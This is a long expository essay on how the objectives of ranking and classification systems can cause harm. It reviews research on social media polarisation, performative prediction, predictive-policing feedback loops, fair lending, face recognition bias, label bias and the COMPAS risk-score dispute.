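The researcher Jonathan Stray told Tech Policy Press that the popular idea of a "filter bubble", in which algorithms hide opposing views, seems to be false. Studies have found that news chosen by algorithms is no less ideologically diverse than news chosen by people. He still thought social media was "definitely involved" in polarisation.

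### The small audience for extreme content

A 2024 review in *Nature* by Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, David Rothschild and two colleagues found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people who are strongly motivated to look for it. This suggests that ranking is not drawing ordinary users towards extremism, since many more of them would then see extreme material. Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people who come to YouTube for baking videos to end up at Nazi websites. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2023) cites a study of YouTube that found little evidence that the platform's recommendations were driving attention.

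A small audience can still do serious damage. Budak and her colleagues want platforms to be held accountable for the false and extreme content that reaches these heavy consumers, and Reissman, summarising the review for the University of Pennsylvania, lists better measurement of extremist fringes among its recommendations. Evidence about Nazi websites also doesn't settle the question of ordinary political abuse, because an insulting post about the other party is usually neither false nor extremist and could reach far more people.

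### Polarisation among people who rarely go online

The most widely cited evidence against blaming the internet for polarisation compares age groups. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, combined nine measures from a long-running American election survey into one index. The measures included affective polarisation and how often people voted for the same party in different contests. In 2012, about 80 per cent of adults aged 18 to 39 used social media, compared with less than 20 per cent of those aged 75 and over. But between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.05 in the younger group and by 0.38 in the older one.

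The published version of the study used eight measures and extended the data to 2016. Affective polarisation grew three times as fast among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39, according to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017). The Polarization Research Lab reports in a review of the study that rising internet use could account for at most 17 per cent of the overall increase in polarisation.

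That review also identifies several weaknesses. The researchers predicted internet use from a few demographic facts and compared the trends of groups, so they did not estimate the relationship between each person's actual internet use and polarisation. Averaging the measures also hides the fact that two of them, straight-ticket voting and consistency of opinion across issues, rose more among people with high predicted internet use. Comparing age groups cannot rule out that social media polarised the young while something else, such as television, polarised the old.

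Young people could also have influenced their elders, or pushed politicians and broadcasters towards more extreme positions that older people then heard. Gentzkow acknowledged these possibilities in an essay for Stanford's alumni magazine. In a brief for the Cato Institute, he and his co-authors replied that such indirect effects would have to be quite large compared with the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause. That seems right for the period they studied. But their data end in 2016 and cover internet use in general, so they are only indirect evidence about engagement ranking.

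*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) compares 12 wealthy democracies using 149 surveys from about four decades. In the United States, the average gap in party ratings grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. Among the other countries, polarisation rose more slowly in five and fell in six. Across countries, the trend in polarisation was weakly or negatively associated with growth in the share of people getting news online, and more strongly associated with how far political elites had moved apart. But after 2000 polarisation rose in every country except Britain and Germany, which fits an explanation based on the internet better than the trends over the full four decades do. Twelve countries are too few to establish the cause from either pattern.

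Studies that directly examine people's social media use give this view less support. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies linked heavy use to greater polarisation, and the studies designed to identify causes largely found the same. But the effects may be small. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* reports an association of 0.03 standard deviations between Twitter use and affective polarisation in comparisons of the same people at different times.

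If people's existing divisions explain most of the hostility, users should say they want much the same posts that an engagement-ranked feed shows them, which surveys can check. Replacing that feed with a chronological one should also barely change how they feel about the other party. Experiments that change only the ranking, such as those Meta allowed during the 2020 American election, can test this.

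## The view that no objective is enough by itself

A welfare office could have perfect labels and a threshold that everyone accepts, and still treat applicants unfairly. Caseworkers might follow the software's advice for some people and overrule it for others. Applicants might learn which answers lead to an investigation and change theirs. Some researchers therefore doubt that a better formula would fix most of the problem. They think the harm comes from optimising a single quantity in an institution whose staff have their own habits, and among people who react to the system.

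### The people and procedures around a formula

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object to the way computer scientists use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. They argue that fairness is a property of a court or an employer, and that software is only one part of either. They name five "abstraction traps":

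- The framing trap is checking a model for fairness without considering the people who act on its output.
- The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail, which can happen even between two courts.
- The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the organisation that adopts it.
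- The solutionism trap is forgetting that the best remedy may involve no technology at all.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" illustrates the framing trap with the risk scores that American judges see when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. A designer may promise that the score, used with certain thresholds, will keep racial disparities below some limit. But judges don't always follow the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it recommends detaining 30 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white ones. If judges overrule it for 3 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones, they will detain 27 Black defendants and 20 white ones, even though the recommended detention rates were equal.

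The formalism trap is harder to escape, because what people mean by fairness is only partly about outcomes. It is illegal for an American employer to fire someone because of her race, but it may be legal to fire the same person for another reason. Regulators do have a numerical guideline that treats a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is below 80 per cent of another's. A fairness constraint would capture only this guideline, which is just the start of the legal argument. The employer can reply that the test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can then point to an equally effective test that discriminates less.

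Mathematicians have also proved that no algorithm can satisfy every attractive definition of fairness at once, except in special cases. Ben Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, blames this impasse on analysing one decision in isolation. He wants reformers to also consider the inequalities that precede a decision and what happens to people after it. For instance, unequal error rates would do less damage if the penalty for a high risk score were milder.

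*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to software that recommends vacancies to jobseekers. If the software learns from biased hiring, some people will see fewer suitable jobs. Their caseworker may be unable to explain why, and there may be no complaints procedure. De Troya and colleagues conclude that a fair algorithm also needs caseworkers with the power to correct it, a working complaints channel, and enforced laws.

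People may also manipulate a measure once it matters to them. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives the example of waiting-time targets in English emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, or kept patients waiting outside in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent said they had been. Waiting time is a reasonable thing to measure, so the trouble came more from the pressure to meet the target than from the choice of proxy. Publishers respond similarly to changes in a feed's ranking.

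Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving the people the system affects. They advise against reducing the measures to one score. A feed needs a single score to rank items, but a platform could follow this advice when judging whether the ranking works. Nearly all their examples are failures, so they cannot show how often a target does more harm than good.

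These arguments show that a good objective can fail in a bad institution, but not that the institution usually matters more than the objective. In the American health-care case, a new label would have changed the racial mix of patients far more than the doctors' oversight did.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Many predictions also influence what they predict, a difficulty that would remain even if staff followed the software perfectly. A platform that predicts someone will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. A traffic app that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a mathematical framework for such cases. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed.

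In ordinary machine learning, a model with settings *θ* has a risk, which is its average loss on a fixed distribution of data *D*. Performative prediction replaces *D* with *D*(*θ*), the data that appear after an institution starts using the model. The performative risk is then

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*))

The model appears twice, so there are two ways to reduce the risk. One is to predict existing behaviour better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The other is to change people's behaviour so that it is easier to predict, which they call steering.

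Suppose that 10 per cent of users would watch a video if the platform did not promote it, and that the platform promotes it more when it predicts a larger audience. Suppose also that the share who watch is 0.1 + 0.6 × the predicted share. If the platform first predicts 10 per cent, 16 per cent will watch. If it retrains on that result and predicts 16 per cent, 19.6 per cent will watch. With further retraining, the prediction and the outcome both approach 25 per cent, where they are equal.

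A model at that point is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best possible model for the data its own use produces. An engineer who checked it against fresh data would find nothing to correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, because the evidence never contradicts the belief.

Yet the stable prediction doesn't have the lowest error. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and what each user does (1 for watching, 0 for not), predicting 25 per cent gives an average loss of 0.1875. Predicting zero gives 0.1, because the platform then hides the video and few people watch it. A system that minimised performative risk would hide the video even if people would have enjoyed it, because hiding it makes their behaviour easier to predict.

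Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* is how far the data shift when the model changes, *γ* is how sharply the loss curves as the model's settings move, and *β* is how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which is 0.6 in the video example. If people reacted strongly enough to the model, retraining might never settle.

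*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated, even in a very demanding sense, on the outcomes it causes and still have the worst performative risk of any predictor. For example, a lender could make a group's high predicted default rate come true by charging its members more, and the resulting records would support the prediction. This weakens the defence that unequal results from a calibrated score merely reflect the facts.

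Researchers disagree about the remedy. Much of the mathematical work looks for training methods that reach a stable or optimal model. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects that aim, arguing that every applied model changes its surroundings, and calls instead for institutions to stay continuously involved. Neither position follows from the framework. It shows that fresh data may fail to reveal a harm, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

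### Police patrols and their own records

The basic framework assumes that a given model produces the same data however long it has been in use. Police records accumulate, so an early chance difference can have lasting effects. For example, two districts might have equal crime, but the police happen to have recorded 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. Each day, software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol records one incident there. After 100 days the records are 111 and 10, and the software's prediction that the patrol would find crime in the first district has been correct every day.

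*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a less extreme rule, in which the police choose a district at random, with each district's chance proportional to its recorded crime. The paper models this as an urn of red and black balls. Drawing a red ball represents visiting one district, and if the patrol finds a crime there, another red ball goes into the urn.

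When the districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting numbers and is unrelated to crime. With 11 red balls and 10 of the other colour, the share averages 52 per cent but can easily end up near 40 or 65. The result is worse when crime rates differ even slightly. If a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the second district will eventually receive all the patrols.

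Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the police go. Ensign and colleagues found that adding these reports reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. They also used data on drug crime in Oakland to simulate PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other American cities used. In one comparison, 56.7 per cent of patrols should have gone to the area with the most recorded incidents, based on estimated drug use. PredPol's allocation varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at that figure.

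Their repair filters the software's data without changing the software. If police visit district A on 90 per cent of days and B on 10 per cent, the department should discard 90 per cent of the incidents that patrols discover in A and 10 per cent of those in B. If both districts have equal crime, nine visits to A then add as much to the record as one visit to B. With this filter, PredPol's predictions in the simulations fluctuated around the right answer.

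The success of this repair supports only part of the third view. A more accurate model of the old records would not have broken the loop, so the objective was insufficient. But a programmer could break it without police reform. The filter works only if patrols visit every district at least occasionally, because discarding records from one district doesn't provide any about another. It also depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one district, the filtered records will still overstate crime there.

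### Fair lending and later credit scores

Feedback can also undermine the fairness constraints that designers add to an objective. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled a bank that lends to two groups and examined how the loans changed borrowers' credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it expects to profit only when that chance is above 80 per cent.

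| Chance of repayment | Expected change in borrower's score | Profitable for the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +41.25 | Yes |
| 75% | +18.75 | No |
| 60% | −15 | No |

A bank that cares only about profit will refuse the borrowers in the middle row, who would benefit on average from a loan. A fairness constraint that makes the bank lend to them helps their group. But if the constraint makes the bank also lend to borrowers in the bottom row, it hurts the people it was meant to help.

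Liu and colleagues tested this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming a population that was 18 per cent Black and 82 per cent white. They required the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The bank could comply by lending less to white applicants or more to Black ones. Because white applicants were far more numerous, refusing them would have cost more, so the most profitable way to comply was largely to lend more to Black applicants. With the four-to-one ratio, the bank lent to so many Black applicants who were likely to default that the average Black score was expected to fall.

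The result depends heavily on the bank's costs. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank was so cautious that requiring equal lending rates did not lead it to make harmful loans. Neither pursuing profit alone nor a different constraint, equal lending rates among people who would repay, lowered the average Black score at either ratio. If a bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, a constraint is more likely to help, because the bank has been turning away good borrowers.

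This study used a simulation and didn't follow real borrowers. The simulation leaves out any harm a refusal might do to the applicant's score and any benefit from what the loan paid for, such as a car that someone needs to get to work. The study shows that fair-lending rules can backfire despite good intentions, but not how often they do.

Liu and colleagues propose another objective, under which the bank would maximise the disadvantaged group's expected improvement, subject to a limit on lost profit. This requires a reliable forecast of how loans affect scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) relaxes that requirement with a training method that learns from past records of what happened to people after a classifier's decisions. Someone who thinks the problem is a wrong choice of objective could fairly cite both proposals as support. They suggest that an objective can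 take people's reactions into account if someone has measured them, but for many systems no one has.

### Division from sharing and following

For social media, the corresponding argument is that division would arise from the way people share posts and choose whom to follow, however posts are ranked. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by building a small platform with 500 simulated users. Each user was a language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, playing a character drawn from an American election survey. The character had an age, income, religion, party and interests, and the model added an occupation and hobbies.

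At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts by strangers.

Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times. Only about 8 per cent of follows connected users of different political affiliations. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90 per cent of reposts. More partisan users also tended to have more followers, although the correlation was weak, at 0.11 on average and 0.01 in one run.

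They then tried six remedies, in stronger forms than a company would be likely to adopt.

| Change to the platform | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in time order | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203 | Partisan users gained a larger advantage, and people still followed their own side |
| Demote much-reposted posts | The most-followed user had 132 followers | No measurable effect on partisan division |
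| Promote posts from the other party | Very little | Users kept engaging with their own side |
| Promote posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | Cross-party follows rose to about 13 in 100, and partisan users lost much of their advantage | A few high-scoring posts attracted more of the attention |
| Hide repost and follower counts | Very little | Users reposted and followed more, along the same party lines |
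| Hide users' biographies | Very little | Division and inequality stayed about the same |

The fourth remedy is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to approve of. It reduced partisan division more than the other remedies did, but most of the division remained.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to how reposts build the network. When someone reposts an angry post, their followers see who wrote it, and some start following that person. The author's next post then reaches more people who are likely to repost it. A ranking rule affects which posts people see today, but past reactions still have an effect through who follows whom.

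Their claim that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms goes too far. In the basic version of the simulation, half of what users saw was popular posts by strangers, which is a simple kind of engagement ranking. The time-ordered version is a better test, and its users still sorted themselves by party. So the simulation supports the claim that separation can arise without engagement ranking. It provides much less evidence about hostility, because it recorded follows and reposts, not what users felt about the other party.

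A more basic objection is that simulated users are weak evidence about people. A language model told to play a Republican may produce a caricature, which may come from the social media posts that researchers are trying to explain. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other models, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, but models trained on similar text could share the fault. They accept that such simulations are hard to validate and call their findings a starting point.

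*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has at least one author from Meta, is a partial reply. It describes a simulation in which 13,835 artificial users reacted to real posts from X while the researchers tried three ways of increasing the users' exposure to verified news. The researchers compared the results of one method, adding news to the feed, with those of an experiment on people. The effects were in the same direction and, for a given amount of added news, similar in size. This match is encouraging for research on who clicks on news, but the comparison doesn't test whether artificial users choose whom to follow, or come to dislike opponents, as people do.

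### What should happen if this view is right

If no objective is enough by itself, a corrected classifier should perform worse in use than in tests on old records, because those tests leave out how staff act on its scores and how people adapt to them. The same software should also produce different disparities in different offices. Changes to procedure, such as checking some cases at random or giving people a quick appeal, should remove harm that remains after designers improve the label. Amsterdam's trial of its welfare check is one case where a model's results in tests can be compared with its results in use.

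If this view is right, a new ranking rule on a feed should change which posts get attention, but people should still mostly follow their own side. Any drop in hostility should get smaller as users and publishers adjust to the rule. Short experiments on a few users could miss this adjustment, because everyone else would still be posting for the old ranking.

The view would be wrong about a particular system if designers changed only its target and the harm stayed low through years of ordinary use. Tests on existing records, like those done on the health-care algorithm, can't show whether this would happen. Supporters of the view also need to say in advance which procedure or reaction they expect to cause harm. Otherwise they could blame the institution for any remaining harm, so no result would count against the view.

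## How the most accurate classifier can fail a group

A classifier's error rates can differ between groups because of the records it learns from, or because it is trained to maximise overall accuracy. Changing the objective doesn't correct false records, and maximising overall accuracy can favour the largest group even when the records are perfect. Both problems can occur in the same system.

### The majority's weight in the average

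Suppose a classifier serves 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and its engineers have to choose between two rules.

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 27 (3%) | 30 (30%) | 57 | 94.3% |
| Rule 2 | 54 (6%) | 10 (10%) | 64 | 93.6% |

An engineer who maximises accuracy will pick Rule 1, which has an error rate ten times as high for group B as for group A. It makes 27 fewer errors than Rule 2 in group A and 20 more in group B. This can happen even when nobody intends harm and, unlike in the health-care case, all the labels are correct. If group B made up more than about 13 per cent of the population, Rule 2 would make fewer errors overall.

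Gupta, Cotter and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the majority" in *Proxy Fairness* (2018). They say the risk is greater when a model is inflexible or its features don't distinguish the groups. The two groups' interests conflict here only because the classifier has to apply a single rule to everyone. If it could apply Rule 1 to group A and Rule 2 to group B, it would make only 37 errors.

### Too few examples, or the wrong features

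A model also has less data to learn from when a group is small. Gupta and colleagues give the example of Montana, which has fewer Indonesian restaurants than Chinese ones, so a recommendation system there will predict less accurately who will like an Indonesian one. Engineers could raise the penalty for errors about Indonesian restaurants, but that wouldn't supply the missing examples.

An experiment in the same paper shows that correcting a classifier for each group can fail on new data. The classifier chose items for a list of recommendations in 24 languages, and three-quarters of its examples were in English. The researchers added a correction for each language so that the share of its items recommended would match the share that deserved it. On the training data, the average mismatch fell from 12 percentage points to zero. On new data it rose from 24.0 to 25.3 points, because the corrections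 for rare languages had fitted chance patterns in a handful of examples. Correcting only the ten most common languages reduced the mismatch to 22.8 points, but most of the remaining mismatch was in the other 14.

More examples won't help much if the features carry too little information about a group. Speech recognition may need extra acoustic measurements for tonal languages, in which pitch changes a word's meaning. Some groups are also harder to classify than others. For example, it is harder to judge the weight of people who wear loose clothes.

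### Face recognition since "Gender Shades"

Software that analyses faces made these problems widely known. In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify the sex of a person in a photograph. The programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Researchers still cite the study to argue that training data with too few people from some groups lead to discrimination. But those programs are now many years old, and classifying someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are.

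The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms. An algorithm scores the similarity of two photographs, and a score above a threshold counts as a match. The match is false if the photographs show different people. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation of NIST's results, reports that false match rates vary by group for most of the algorithms submitted. One algorithm from 2023 had a false match rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

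Searching a database makes the difference more serious, because each search may involve many comparisons. Suppose the person in the photograph is not in the database, but 100 people of the same sex, age group and nationality are. If each comparison is independent, those rates imply a 75 per cent chance of at least one false match for the Nigerian woman and a 0.6 per cent chance for the Polish man. Some search programs don't make a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure their errors directly.

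NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches largely to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, mainly because some people have similar faces. They can also become more common in a group that was under-represented in the training images. Grother points out that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. False match rates also depend on the threshold, which NIST sets for each algorithm to produce an overall rate of 3 in 100,000. Even with an overall rate that low, the rate for a particular group can be much higher.

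British police make about 25,000 searches a month of a database of around 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the facial recognition algorithm they were using. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the database, but in some circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include people from certain groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates as 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women.

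These figures may not describe everyday police searches, because the analysts measured them at a lower accuracy setting, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained about getting fewer potential suspects from a more accurate version. If so, some of the disparity came from the police's wish for more leads, and better training data alone would not have removed it.

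Newer software has done better. The police were using version 5.5 of a program that had reached version 5.9, and its maker said the updates had greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the algorithm chosen for a new national service has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory reported on a program for live video. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* says that differences between groups were not statistically significant at thresholds of 55 and 63, but it gives no such result for 50, the lowest threshold considered. When false matches are very rare, a test can miss a real difference. Still,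 a police force can now choose a program with much smaller measured disparities than the one tested in 2025. The published results don't show whether its developers achieved this with better data or a different training objective.

### Missing people and wrong labels

People may blame scarce data too much for unequal results. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on deliberately damaged data and tested them on undamaged data. They made eight comparisons across seven datasets, using two different pairs of groups in one dataset.

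In one set of experiments, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept the group but changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, as a prejudiced official might. Among people whose true label was favourable, they then measured how much more often the model correctly predicted that label for the advantaged group than for the disadvantaged group. The table gives this gap, in percentage points, for five of the comparisons. The second column shows how well the other features reveal group membership, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfectly).

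| Prediction and groups | How well features reveal the group | Original data | Group left out | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, married and unmarried | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Employment, white and other ethnic groups | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
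| No reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Removing 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group changed the gap by no more than three points in any of the eight comparisons. Removing the whole group usually made little difference, though it more than doubled the gap between men and women in the income data. Wrong labels often did much more damage. Changing a fifth of the labels produced a statistically significant increase in the gap in four of the eight comparisons.

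A model trained without data from a group applies the pattern it learned from everyone else to that group, which may work well if the groups are similar. If the training data includes the group but its labels are biased, the model can learn the bias. Ceccon and colleagues therefore suggest that adding data with biased labels may be worse for a group than leaving the group out. When a fifth of the labels were changed, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons.

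The evidence for that claim is weak. The difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one comparison, between married and unmarried people, where leaving out the unmarried narrowed the gap by 13 points. Leaving them out narrowed it by 7 points even with the original labels. A gap can also shrink because the advantaged group does worse, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the other group benefited. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the results as an excuse for not trying to include people.

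The broader finding about labels is more convincing, but the experiments changed labels at random within a group, whereas real officials might misjudge only certain members of it. The data treated as undamaged also kept any errors in the original datasets, such as crimes for which nobody was arrested.

Deleting the column that records sex or race doesn't solve the problem, because other features can reveal it. Researchers call these features proxies, a different sense of the word from "proxy objective". The income data, for example, contain the categories "husband" and "wife", and a model can predict a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray.

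Biased labels generally did the most harm where the features revealed the group most clearly. A model can then learn to give lower scores specifically to that group. In the employment data, where the features revealed much less, the biased labels also made the model miss more qualified white people, so the gap between the groups grew less. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features from the income data one by one, the biased labels affected the gap less.

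But revealing features are useful when the labels are right. In the first example, they could reduce the classifier's errors from 57 to 37. Whether to delete them therefore depends largely on how much the designers trust the labels.

### When badly served users leave

Maximising average accuracy can also change who is in the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that people can stop using. For each group,

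users in the next round = current users × share who stay + new users

The share of a group that stays falls as the group's average loss rises. The company then retrains its model on everyone who remains, again minimising the average loss across all of them.

In one of their examples, a service must choose a single setting for everyone. One group's ideal setting is 1 and the other's is −1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from their group's ideal. If the groups are equally large, the best setting on average is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. The share of users who stay is e^(−loss), so 37 per cent of each group remain.

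Now suppose, with invented numbers, that each group gains 1,000 new users per round, but the first has 1,700 users and the second 1,500. The best average setting moves slightly towards the first group, to 0.06. About 42 per cent of the first group stay and 32 per cent of the second, so the first group's lead grows from 200 users to 221, and to 244 after another round. Equal treatment was possible at the start, but even a small imbalance will keep growing.

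Whether this happens depends on how much improving results for one group worsens them for the other, and on how readily dissatisfied users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with high accuracy for two equally large groups. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and in most runs accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, even though a rule that was accurate for both groups existed throughout.

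The most direct remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. In the example with 900 and 100 people, this would select Rule 2, because its error rate for the worst-served group is 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Rule 1. But many services don't know which users belong to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimisation. The designer specifies the size of the smallest group that needs protection, which limits how far the data can be reweighted. The method then minimises the loss under the least favourable reweighting within that limit.

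In practice, training ignores people whose loss is below a cutoff and squares the excess for everyone else. With a cutoff of 0.4, losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.01 and 1.21. The person with the largest loss dominates the calculation, whatever their group. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the average loss of any group of at least the specified size cannot exceed the quantity being minimised. In their simulation, the method kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80 per cent.

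They also tested the new method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in varying proportions, and collected ratings from 1,000 online workers who used the suggestions to copy out tweets. When African-American English was the minority dialect, the method raised the median satisfaction of people typing it from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the software from 70 to 85 per cent. Satisfaction among people typing Standard American English fell only slightly. The researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers didn't necessarily speak the ones they typed. The long-term effects came from a simulation based on the workers' answers.

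If all mistakes count equally, the method can't distinguish 30 errors concentrated in group B from 30 errors scattered across the population, so it would still select Rule 1 with its 57 errors. It needs a loss that measures how badly the model serves each person, and that loss must differ more between groups than within them. Even then, the people with the highest losses may have unusual or faulty data rather than belong to a group that has suffered discrimination, and a malicious user could imitate a badly served minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

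### What a new objective can repair

Changing the objective works best against majority weighting, including when that weighting causes users to leave. Designers who know people's groups can give more weight to errors on a small group or train on the worst-served group. They may lose some overall accuracy, but the data already contain the information needed for a better rule.

When labels are biased, a new objective can make things worse. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) give an example in which 200 people in group A and 300 in group B truly qualify for a favourable decision. The labels for group A are correct, but a quarter of the labels for group B are wrong. The rule that best fits the labels approves all 200 qualified people in group A but only 200 of the 300 in group B.

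Now the designer adds a fairness constraint: the model must approve the same share of the people labelled as qualified in each group. The best rule that meets it approves 50 per cent of them in both groups, so it looks fair when judged by the labels. But it approves only 100 of the 200 people in group A who are actually qualified, half as many as before, and still approves 200 of the 300 in group B. Wang and colleagues propose estimating how often the labels are wrong in each group and adjusting both the loss and the constraint to correct for this.

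Training on the largest losses has a similar problem. If caseworkers have wrongly marked some honest welfare applicants as suspicious, a model that correctly gives those applicants low suspicion scores will have a large loss on their cases. Giving these cases extra weight will push the model towards repeating the caseworkers' mistakes.

Scarce data requires new examples, and uninformative features require new measurements. Biased labels require a better record of the outcome, or at least a reliable estimate of the errors in the labels. In Amsterdam, for example, someone would have had to check a sample of cases independently to learn how much the caseworkers' judgement had shaped the labels. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing, because biased labels in the test data would hide the problem.

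## What equal treatment costs in accuracy

A designer who wants a classifier to treat two groups equally must first decide which rate should be equal, because several reasonable choices are incompatible with one another. The loss in accuracy depends on that decision. Both issues drew wide attention in 2016, when journalists and a software company disagreed about a tool that American courts use to assess defendants.

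### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores each defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. Race is not one of its inputs. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared defendants' scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether police arrested them again within two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest.

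| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share rearrested | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share not flagged among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share rearrested among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

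ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Northpointe, the tool's maker, rejected this in *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a high score predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups (last row of the table). ProPublica accepted that about 60 per cent of flagged defendants in each group were rearrested, but replied that the wrong predictions still affected the groups unequally.

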